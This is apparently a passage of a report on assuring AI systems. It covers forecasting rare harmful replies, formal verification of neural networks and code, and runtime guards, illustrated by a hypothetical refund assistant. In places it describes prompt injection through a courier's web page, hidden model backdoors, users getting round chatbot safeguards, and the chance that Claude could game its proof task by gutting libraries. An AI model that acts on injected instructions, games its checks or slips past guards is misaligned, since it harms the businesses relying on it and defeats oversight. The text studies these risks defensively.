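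Because a model draws its words at random, the same message can produce a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one the next. The elicitation probability of a message is the chance that a single reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Testers who draw one reply per message find out only whether that reply was bad. If they draw many replies, or calculate the probability of a particular bad reply from the model's token probabilities, they can distinguish a message with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 from one with a probability of one in a billion.

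The riskiest messages matter most for a large release. Q(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one message in *n* reaches or exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the probability for the worst message in a thousand, and Q(1,000,000) for the worst in a million. A developer with 1,000 test messages can estimate Q(1,000) but has to extrapolate to Q(1,000,000).

Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

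ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p* but spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of messages with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

This is a straight line, so the developer can fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer messages.

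Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages for the chance that the assistant will pay a refund it shouldn't. The line through the ten highest scores passes through a probability of 0.0001 for one message in 100 and 0.001 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in *n* then adds about 0.29 to the score:

| One message in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (fitted) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
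| 1,000 (fitted) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 0.05 |

If the shop had generated only one reply to each test message, it would probably have seen no wrong refunds. The forecast is that the riskiest of next month's million messages has about a one in 20 chance of getting a wrong refund. If the customer keeps sending that message, the assistant will probably soon pay.

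The overall risk can be high even if no single message is dangerous. If each of a million messages has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a wrong refund, the shop should expect about ten. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the line to forecast the chance of at least one failure across all messages.

They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models of the time, using questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 test questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75 per cent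 of cases whether the riskiest question would succeed more than half the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a forecast that rough can be enough to decide whether a release needs another safeguard. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues vary only the number of messages and assume that test and live messages come from the same distribution. They point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

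### Later tests of the extrapolation

Estimating a small probability by drawing replies from a model takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful replies, drew replies from this unsafe version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a hundredth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing replies from the original model.

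The same experiments show why single replies are a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 per cent of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates could help predict both average and worst-case risk on requests they had not tested. However, rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

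Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) reported less favourable results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Using real WildChat messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the scores continue along a straight line beyond the test, though the line may bend. The second is that the test includes the kinds of message that will cause the worst failures in use. The second may explain why the forecasts did worse here than in the original experiments. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the questions about a substance from a single instruction, so the questions were probably more alike than messages from real users.

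Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to an agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most of the grids had no traps, but about 0.15 per cent had many. A test of 96 grids would usually include none with many traps, while a release covering 1,920 would include about three. The test scores would then show only how the agent behaves without traps. If that reveals little about how it behaves among traps, no forecaster can do better from the same evidence.

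The researchers retrained the agent so that its results on ordinary grids better predicted its worst results. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's performance. Training the agent simply to avoid bad results cut the error by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically, the first method cut the error by a factor of 52 and the second by a factor of 26. The training needs many examples of the rare cases, so it helps only with dangers that the developer already knows how to produce.

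### Failures that escape both methods

If a model fails badly in one conversation in ten million, a service with a billion conversations a month would have about 100 such failures. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one, and the audit might miss it even then. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about three in 100,000 conversations.

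Extrapolation can predict such a failure if it is an extreme form of something that already appears in the test. If the refund assistant becomes a little more likely to give in as customers plead harder, the scores of ordinary pleading messages help predict the effect of the most persuasive one. But if the failure happens only when a courier's page contains a particular hidden instruction, ordinary messages may give no sign of it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky.

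A new ability causes a different problem, which a larger sample of old conversations doesn't solve. If the shop starts letting the assistant change delivery addresses, last month's messages will contain few requests to do so, because customers knew that it couldn't. Customers also change what they ask for once they see what the assistant will do. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive versions of a similar product and are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

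The first realistic evidence about such an ability comes from people using it. Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among live messages and refitting the line as new messages arrive. The shop could first give the new ability to a small share of its customers, then extend it to each larger group only if the forecast risk of misbehaviour for that group was acceptably low.

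## What can be proved about a learned system

A proof can cover every possible message, whereas tests, replayed conversations and extrapolated scores all start from a sample. For example, a short proof shows that the refund function never brings the total refunded on an order above its price, whatever dates the courier sends. Suppose the shop has already refunded *r* on an order, and *r* is no more than the price *p*. The function then pays either *p* − *r*, which brings the total to *p*, or nothing, which leaves it at *r*.

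Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to show that a system meets its specification. It needs a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment (which inputs can arrive, and how the world reacts to the outputs), and a property precise enough to be either true or false.

The refund assistant's supplier has an exact model of the system, because the weights and code define every step of the calculation. A shop that only rents access to the assistant doesn't have that model.

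The simplest model of the environment allows any sequence of tokens up to the longest that the assistant accepts. A proof with this model would cover both honest customers and attackers, but it would have to hold for even the most cunning message anyone could write. Some claims also need a model of more than the possible messages. For example, to prove that the assistant pays only for parcels that really came back, the shop would need to model how the courier's web page relates to the parcels.

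The shop can precisely state some properties it may want to prove, such as "the total refunded never exceeds the price paid", but "the assistant answers complaints fairly" is too vague. "The assistant pays if the customer returned the item in time" is also imprecise, because the assistant reads text and nobody has defined mathematically which texts are good evidence of a return.

### A proof by hand

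A neural network consists mostly of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them. One common step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

Take a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, which can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*).

Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* is never more than 1. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

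The quickest method follows the range of possible values through the network. Since *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* both lie between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For *y* to reach 2, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* would both have to equal 1, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. The method doesn't rule this case out because it bounds the two ReLUs separately.

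Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

- If *a* ≥ *b*, the second ReLU is zero and *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1.
- If *a* < *b*, the first ReLU is zero and *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1.

This proves the claim for every input. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Many of these cases can never occur. In the example, the two ReLUs cannot both be positive at once. A good verifier (a program that searches for proofs) rules out large groups of impossible cases together.

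A verifier can also replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2, so

*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1.

The *a*s and *b*s cancel, and the proof needs no cases. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true values add up from layer to layer, and the bound may again be too loose. The verifier then splits one ReLU into its two cases, draws tighter lines for each and recomputes the bound. If the claim is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, such as *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 for the claim that *y* never exceeds 0.9.

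### Aircraft advice and altered images

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied formal verification to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. It took in data such as the speeds and courses of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advised turning or staying on course.

The researchers extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Their program could leave a ReLU undecided while it searched for a solution and split it into cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the intruder was far enough away, and never if it was close and on a collision course. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified.

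These proofs were possible partly because the network's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "close and on a collision course" as a set of inequalities. The proofs cover only the network's advice. Whether the aircraft avoids the intruder also depends on its sensors, its controls and what the intruder does.

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. The aircraft networks are still among the test problems. Proofs about them originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each proof.

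Most of the image problems ask for a robustness certificate, which is a proof that small changes to one particular input can't change the network's answer. If *x* is an image with the correct label *c*, and f_j is the network's score for label *j*, the verifier has to show that

f_c(*x*′) > f_j(*x*′) for every other label *j* and every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most ε.

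A person has labelled the original image, and the certificate extends that label to a small region around it, so nobody needs to define what a cat or a pedestrian looks like.

The problems vary widely in size:

| Network | Weights | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | No "clear of conflict" when a collision threatens |
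| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It uses straight-line bounds and case splitting, much as in the example above. Two researchers built the second-placed verifier, which settled 3,108 problems, in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

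The 94 per cent does not measure how much of machine learning can be verified, because the entrants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include in the main track. Most language models are transformers, but the vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Even VGG16 is small next to the Qwen model that Thinking Machines Lab asked about Richard Feynman, which has about 1,700 times as many weights.

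A network must also be trained in a way that makes certificates possible, which can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel. It correctly classified 84 per cent of a standard set of small images, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, correctly classified 57 per cent, and the verifier could certify 35 per cent. Across six such networks and 60,000 attempted certificates, about 5 per cent of the attempts were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

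The sentence classifier is the closest of these problems to the refund assistant. Its designers wanted to guarantee, for instance, that a chatbot recognises when someone is asking whether it is human. They took such questions, produced many rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a point described by 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing the points for all versions of a question, and used verifiers to try to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label.

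A proof of this kind covers infinitely many points, most of which correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. If that model maps a customer's new wording to a point outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that wording.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed program 94 times. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a running network rounds its numbers, so a proof that one score is very slightly higher than another may not hold on a real chip. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

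### Two arguments that proof is impossible

People sometimes argue that a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 rules out verifying AI. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

The refund example shows why. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever pay out more than the customer paid. Take any program and add a final instruction to pay the customer double. The combined program breaks the rule if the original program finishes, and otherwise never reaches the added instruction. The procedure could therefore tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

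But the theorem concerns a procedure that must work for all programs. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, as with the refund function. The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know".

The theorem also doesn't apply to a class of programs that all finish within a fixed number of steps, such as ReLU networks of a given size, which perform the same number of operations on every input. A verifier can in principle always settle a question about linear inequalities on such a network's inputs and outputs, if necessary by checking all 2ⁿ on/off combinations of its n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues showed that such questions are NP-complete, so no known method answers all of them quickly.

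The same is true of a language model with limits on the length of its input and its reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check one by one but still finite. An agent with no limit on its steps or storage comes closer to the programs covered by Rice's theorem, and a shop can avoid that by capping the number of steps. The practical obstacles are the amount of work a proof takes and the lack of a precise property to prove.

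Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that engineers trust a device because they have a simple theory of how it works and have tested that theory. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 test cases right, nobody has reason to trust the next answer, because the only theory of the program is the table. Similarly, he argues, the only theory of a large neural network is its list of billions of weights, and the only way to use that list is to run the network. He concludes that nobody can deduce a property that holds across a set of inputs, because an arbitrarily small change to the input might completely change the output.

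Taken literally, this conclusion is false. Every robustness certificate proves a general property of a network across infinitely many inputs, and a verifier deduces it from the weights without running the network on each one. The comparison with the table fails because the table's entries are unrelated, while a network is built from sums and ReLUs, so its weights limit how fast its output can change. In the worked example, changing *a* by 0.01 can't change *y* by more than 0.01. A proof also doesn't have to be simple enough for a person to understand, as long as a computer can check it.

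A weaker version of Worden's argument is much easier to defend. The existing certificates mostly cover small regions around known examples, or networks with a few inputs that have a clear physical meaning. A customer who rewords a message replaces whole tokens, which may change the input far more than a slight change to a number would. None of the proofs in the competition shows that a network will handle a new kind of case sensibly. For evidence of that, designers of large models still depend on tests, which have the limits Worden describes.

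### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of approaches to this, with 17 authors who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
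- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate with more computation. For the refund assistant, the specification might require the chance of losing more than £10,000 to wrong refunds in any month to be below one in 1,000. The world model would then have to describe what customers, attackers and couriers might do.

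Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for this approach with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone can hide a backdoor in a model so well that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a code. Testing also relies on live inputs resembling test inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped to cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

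The most obvious objection is that the world model would need more than physics. Physics describes well the loads, wind and water a bridge has to withstand, but no physical law describes what a customer will do after a misleading answer about a refund. Worden, who also favours enclosing neural networks in something provably safe, points out that most people imagine world models as models of the physical world, whereas much of the harm an AI system can do happens through people. He thinks a world model would also have to cover social life and what people believe and intend, and that engineers would have to build it from conventional software, because they couldn't prove anything useful about another neural network.

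Dalrymple and colleagues would accept much of this, since their definition of a world model requires it to include all relevant effects. Where a model can't be exact, they propose that it should overestimate what might happen. For example, a model of the courier's page could allow the page to contain any text, so a proof based on the model would still hold if the page contained an attack.

This works less well if harmless behaviour depends on other people behaving reasonably. If a model of traffic allows other drivers to do anything, no moving car can be proved safe, since another driver could always swerve into it. Engineers therefore have to assume something about how people drive, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true. The Cruise collision shows how an assumption can fail, since a world model in which nobody could be under the car would have allowed a proof that pulling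 over was safe.

Using several world models, with a probability for each, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they may all leave out the same thing. Strigini's calculation about doubt applies here too. Even a 1 per cent chance that the world models have missed a serious danger may account for almost all of the remaining risk, so a better proof would hardly reduce that risk.

The specification raises a similar difficulty. A rule that a system must never cause harm requires definitions of both harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or combining several specifications so that an error in one matters less. Defining harm for each use seems promising for narrow systems, where an engineer can define a safe distance between two aircraft or a maximum payment. It's much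 harder for a general-purpose assistant whose users may ask about anything.

Proofs about a system's effects depend on descriptions of the world that are hard to write and check. Since 2024, the clearest progress has been in finding the proofs themselves, particularly for conventional software.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification of conventional software is decades old but has been too expensive for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that took about two person-years to write and 20 to verify. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream by writing the proofs. Language models suit this job because their mistakes do little damage. A small program called a proof checker tests every step, and if it rejects a proof, the model tries again.

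This forecast soon began to come true. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use). According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

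Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method works. Many open-source projects already use fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. For this they write a fuzz harness, a short program that passes each input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these harnesses into specifications:

1. They compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple design. Extra checks make the program crash visibly if it misuses memory.
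2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux to produce a theorem, which states that the program will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the software produces a new theorem for the repaired version.

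Claude could have cheated at the last step by rewriting a library so that it did nothing and never crashed, so the developers penalised repairs and logged and audited every one.

A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but people do have to trust that the theorem states what they care about, that the models of the processor and Linux are accurate, and that Rocq's checker works. Each proof covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, far too many to test individually.

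Such proofs can also cover a growing range of software. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used.

However, Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification, and they construct an example. A small library lets a program open a block of data, read it piece by piece and close it. If the program requests more data than remains in the block, the library should return only what remains. Because of a bug, it limits each request only to the size of the whole block. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read should return the remaining 24 bytes. Instead, it returns 40, including 16 from beyond the end of the block, where the same program may be keeping unrelated data,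 such as a password.

The fuzz harness for this library opens a block, reads once and closes it. The theorem that the harness never crashes is true, and the checker would accept a correct proof of it. The bug remains because the theorem doesn't cover a second read. The refund function had the same kind of gap, since its code matched a specification that omitted parcels in the post.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with ones that try every permitted sequence of calls to a library. They used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 libraries and checked them by hand. They published the harnesses as challenges because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are harder to find. They think the main difficulty in verification is now deciding what to prove, and no longer finding the proof.

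Some software already has a suitable specification. OpenNET reports Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. This is a stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash, and it was possible because engineers had written down precisely what the code should do.

### The code and the judgement

A language model, Claude, wrote Anthropic's proofs, but the theorems are about ordinary programs made up of explicit instructions, not Claude's weights. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a post calling for more investment in formal methods, makes a similarly limited case for them, as a near-term defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks and not as a general solution to AI safety.

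The refund assistant contains a good deal of ordinary code, including the part that checks the language model's requests and makes payments. The shop could ask for a proof that, for every request this code might receive, the total refunded on an order never exceeds the price paid and the money goes only to the original card. The proof would treat the model as part of the environment and allow it to request anything. It would therefore hold even if the model misread a message, followed a prompt injection or changed in a supplier's update.

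Developers can also verify the software that runs a model. Qin and colleagues did this to make a model's answers repeatable, but repeatable answers can still be wrong.

The model judges whether a particular customer deserves a refund, and the shop has neither a precise property to prove about that judgement nor a practical method of proving it. The shop could make part of the decision provable by moving it into code. If the payment software takes the delivery dates directly from the courier's database and applies the 30-day formula itself, the assistant no longer has to judge whether a parcel was on time. But someone still has to decide what to do about a parcel the courier lost, or a customer who says the item arrived broken. If the shop leaves those decisions to the assistant, the assistant could still refund every order in full to customers who kept the goods, even if the shop has proved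 its payment code correct.

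## Limiting harm without predicting every output

A proof about the shop's payment code assumes nothing about the language model, and engineers can design a whole system the same way. They accept that they can't predict everything a learned component will do, and arrange the software, equipment and staff around it to limit the damage from its mistakes.

### Where to put the trust

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. In their view, engineers need a near-complete understanding of any part that safety depends on, and nobody can get that for machine learning, so the design should trust the learned parts as little as possible. The trustworthiness perspective instead seeks confidence in the learned component itself, through careful choice of training data, testing and analysis. For example, a shop taking the trustworthiness perspective would ask its supplier for evidence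 that the refund assistant understands the returns policy, while one taking the dependability perspective would ask how much money the assistant could lose if it didn't understand the policy at all.

Most real designs fall between the two. One learned component may check another, with simpler checks behind it, the last of which is conventional software that engineers can verify in the usual way.

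Each of these checks is a guard. Using guards is a form of runtime verification, which means checking that a property holds in the situations that actually arise, instead of proving beforehand that it holds in all of them. A guarded system works in four steps:

1. The learned component proposes an action.
2. The guard compares the proposal with a rule.
3. If the proposal passes, the system carries it out.
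4. If it fails, the guard substitutes a fallback that the engineers have already judged to be safe.

### A drone and a car

Suppose a learned pilot flies a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, known as a geofence. The guard lets the pilot fly as it likes while

*d* > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*,

where *d* is the measured distance to the fence, *v* is the drone's speed towards it, *t* is the time the guard needs to take over, *a* is how hard the drone can brake, and *e* is the largest error in its measured position. At 20 metres a second, with half a second to take over, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the right-hand side is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. When the drone gets that close, the guard overrides the pilot and brakes.

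The distance *d* comes from a conventional navigation system and a stored map, so the guard works however badly the learned pilot behaves. The guard doesn't stop the drone from hitting a crane inside the fence, but if leaving the airspace is the only serious hazard, engineers can assure the drone without understanding the learned pilot.

A car could use the same formula to decide when to brake for a pedestrian, with *d* as the distance to her. But the car must first detect her, usually with learned software. If that software misses her, the guard has no value for *d* and doesn't stop the car.

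One option is to give the guard simpler sensing that uses no machine learning, as in some automatic emergency brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Some engineers reply that the variety of accidents matters little in the last second, because by then a car can only brake or swerve. That simplifies the choice of response, but the guard still has to detect the danger in time.

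Designers can sometimes change the task instead. A driverless shuttle on its own track does not need to recognise other traffic, so a conventional guard can protect it much as one protects the drone.

### The Uber collision

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car detected her by radar 5.6 seconds before impact, and its software classified her as a vehicle. Its later classifications, all from lidar, were "other" at 5.2 seconds and vehicle at 4.2. They alternated between the two until 2.7 seconds before impact, then changed to bicycle at 2.6, unknown at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2.

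These labels matter because a car uses an object's type to predict where it will go. A vehicle will probably keep to its lane, while a pedestrian may cross it. The Uber software combined its sensors by giving priority first to one and then to another, and because the label kept changing, the software never worked out her path.

Suppose the car had also had a guard that would brake if the car's path would meet the predicted path of anyone on the road. If the guard had relied on the same software for its predictions, it would have had no path to compare and would have let the car continue. This would have happened even if engineers had proved the braking rule correct and the code free of errors.

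A guard might do better if it ignored what each object was and kept the car out of a generous "safety box" around it, since the Uber's sensors had detected something there for several seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this design but think credible assurance would be hard to provide even for the simpler picture of the world it needs. They say cars now combine sensor data in better ways than the Uber did, but nobody knows how to assure those methods either.

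### Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 times

If one perception system can miss a pedestrian, a second one with different software and training data might see her. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the car needs it to work. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will fail together only once in 100 million. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

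The second factor is one in 10,000 only if a failure of the first system makes a failure of the second no more likely.

Some situations, however, are hard for any system. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard, and each system fails on 10 per cent of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each then fails once in 10,000 demands overall, as before. But both fail on 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 100,000, which is a thousand times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. This happens because the same situations are hard for both systems, even though they share no parts. The Cruise collision may have been such a situation. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels.

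Testing can't easily show that the two systems rarely fail together. Testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that joint failures occur no more than once in 100 million demands.

A second system is still worth having. In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant starts to leave its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers build and verify to the highest standard. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which helps because they are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars, in which varied learned systems prevent most dangerous situations and a simple conventional guard deals with the rest. The designers then don't have to quantify the benefit of variety precisely,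 as long as the guard is good enough by itself. Nobody has yet shown that a simple guard is good enough for city driving.

### Limits for the refund assistant

Ordinary code can enforce some of the shop's rules, as it can the geofence. It can compare a requested refund with the price paid, or check for a warehouse scan, without interpreting any text. Other rules, like the car's, require interpretation. To check a customer's claim that a vase arrived broken, the guard would have to interpret a photograph, which requires a person or another learned model.

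The table separates what the shop's code can enforce whatever the model outputs from what remains a prediction.

| Limit | Holds whatever the model outputs | Remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Refunds stop at a fixed total | How much of the money goes to the wrong people |
| Narrow permissions | The assistant can open only the signed-in customer's records, and refunds go only to the original card | How well it uses the access it has |
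| Reversible actions | Refunds wait 24 hours before the money leaves | Whether anyone notices a mistake in that time |
| Human approval | Refunds above £100 wait for a member of staff | Whether that person decides correctly |
| Learned content filter | Nothing, except that every reply passes through the filter | Whether it recognises a bad reply |

The entries in the middle column depend on the code and its records being correct. If the warehouse scans the wrong parcel, the guard will approve the wrong refund, much as a navigation fault would give the drone's guard wrong information. But a prompt injection can't make this code grant an exception.

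A daily spending cap gives the shop only limited protection. If the assistant correctly pays 100,000 refunds a month, averaging £30 each, it pays out about £100,000 a day, so the cap has to be higher, perhaps £150,000, to allow for busy days. If the assistant started paying everyone, the shop could lose up to £150,000 a day until somebody stopped it. A smaller fault that caused 200 wrong refunds a month would cost about £6,000 and never come near the cap. A separate cap for each customer would be tighter, because few honest customers return very much in one month.

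Permissions also need to be checked in combination. An assistant's job might include both reading a customer's address and opening a courier's web page. If it can also choose what it sends to the outside site, it could disclose the address.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to check decisions for prejudice without needing a guard that can detect it. The system repeats a decision with the person's race or gender changed and compares the results. The shop could do this by changing customers' names, and refer any case to its staff if the decision changes. The test works better if the assistant gives the same answer each time it receives the same input.

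### Fixing the states that matter

Guards leave open how much freedom a model should have between one check and the next. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, proposed an answer in October. They let the model work in any way it likes inside a bounded part of a process, which they call a Deterministic Envelope, and control only the point at which its result takes effect:

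accepted state → free variation → exit check → next accepted state.

Before the model runs, the designers choose which properties of a result matter to the rest of the process. If π(*y*) stands for those properties of a result *y*, two results *y* and *y*′ count as equivalent when π(*y*) = π(*y*′), even if they differ in other ways. For a refund, π might include the order number, the amount, the card and the scan that shows the return. The assistant could then explain the refund in many different ways without affecting the shop's accounts. The designers also set the conditions for acceptance in advance and keep them out of the model's control.

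Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a programming agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid bank account numbers. One version of its code passes every check. A second may work equally well but uses an outside library that the company hasn't approved, so the exit check rejects it. A third is structured differently from the first but has the same relevant properties, so it also passes. However, nobody specified whether the service should accept account numbers with lower-case letters, so two versions could treat them differently and both pass.

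Where to put the check depends on how easily someone can verify a result and undo its effects. This table applies Mandl and colleagues' scheme to the shop:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Accept automatically: moving a courier collection to another day | Accept, then review a sample: sorting complaints by urgency |
| **Irreversible** | Check strictly beforehand: a card refund for a scanned return | Ask a person, or don't use a model: a refund for a vase said to be broken |

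Commercial programming agents already have such boundaries. Mandl and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex needs approval for tool calls marked as destructive, and that GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't approve its own changes. Some products let a second model give the approval. The behaviour of the exit check then varies too, and Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check can be relied on.

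The proposal is a way of thinking about design, and nobody has yet tested whether it makes processes safer or more stable. Its main practical advantage is that designers have to write down what matters before they see the result, although the exit check will miss anything they leave out.

### What guards cost

Guards sometimes stop actions that are fine. Suppose 200 of the assistant's 100,000 refunds would be wrong, and a learned filter flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the right ones. It flags 180 wrong refunds and 998 right ones, so about 85 per cent of its warnings are false alarms. The other 20 wrong refunds still go through. Staff who find nothing wrong in most of the cases they review may start approving them without much thought, and the shop would then lose some of the filter's protection.

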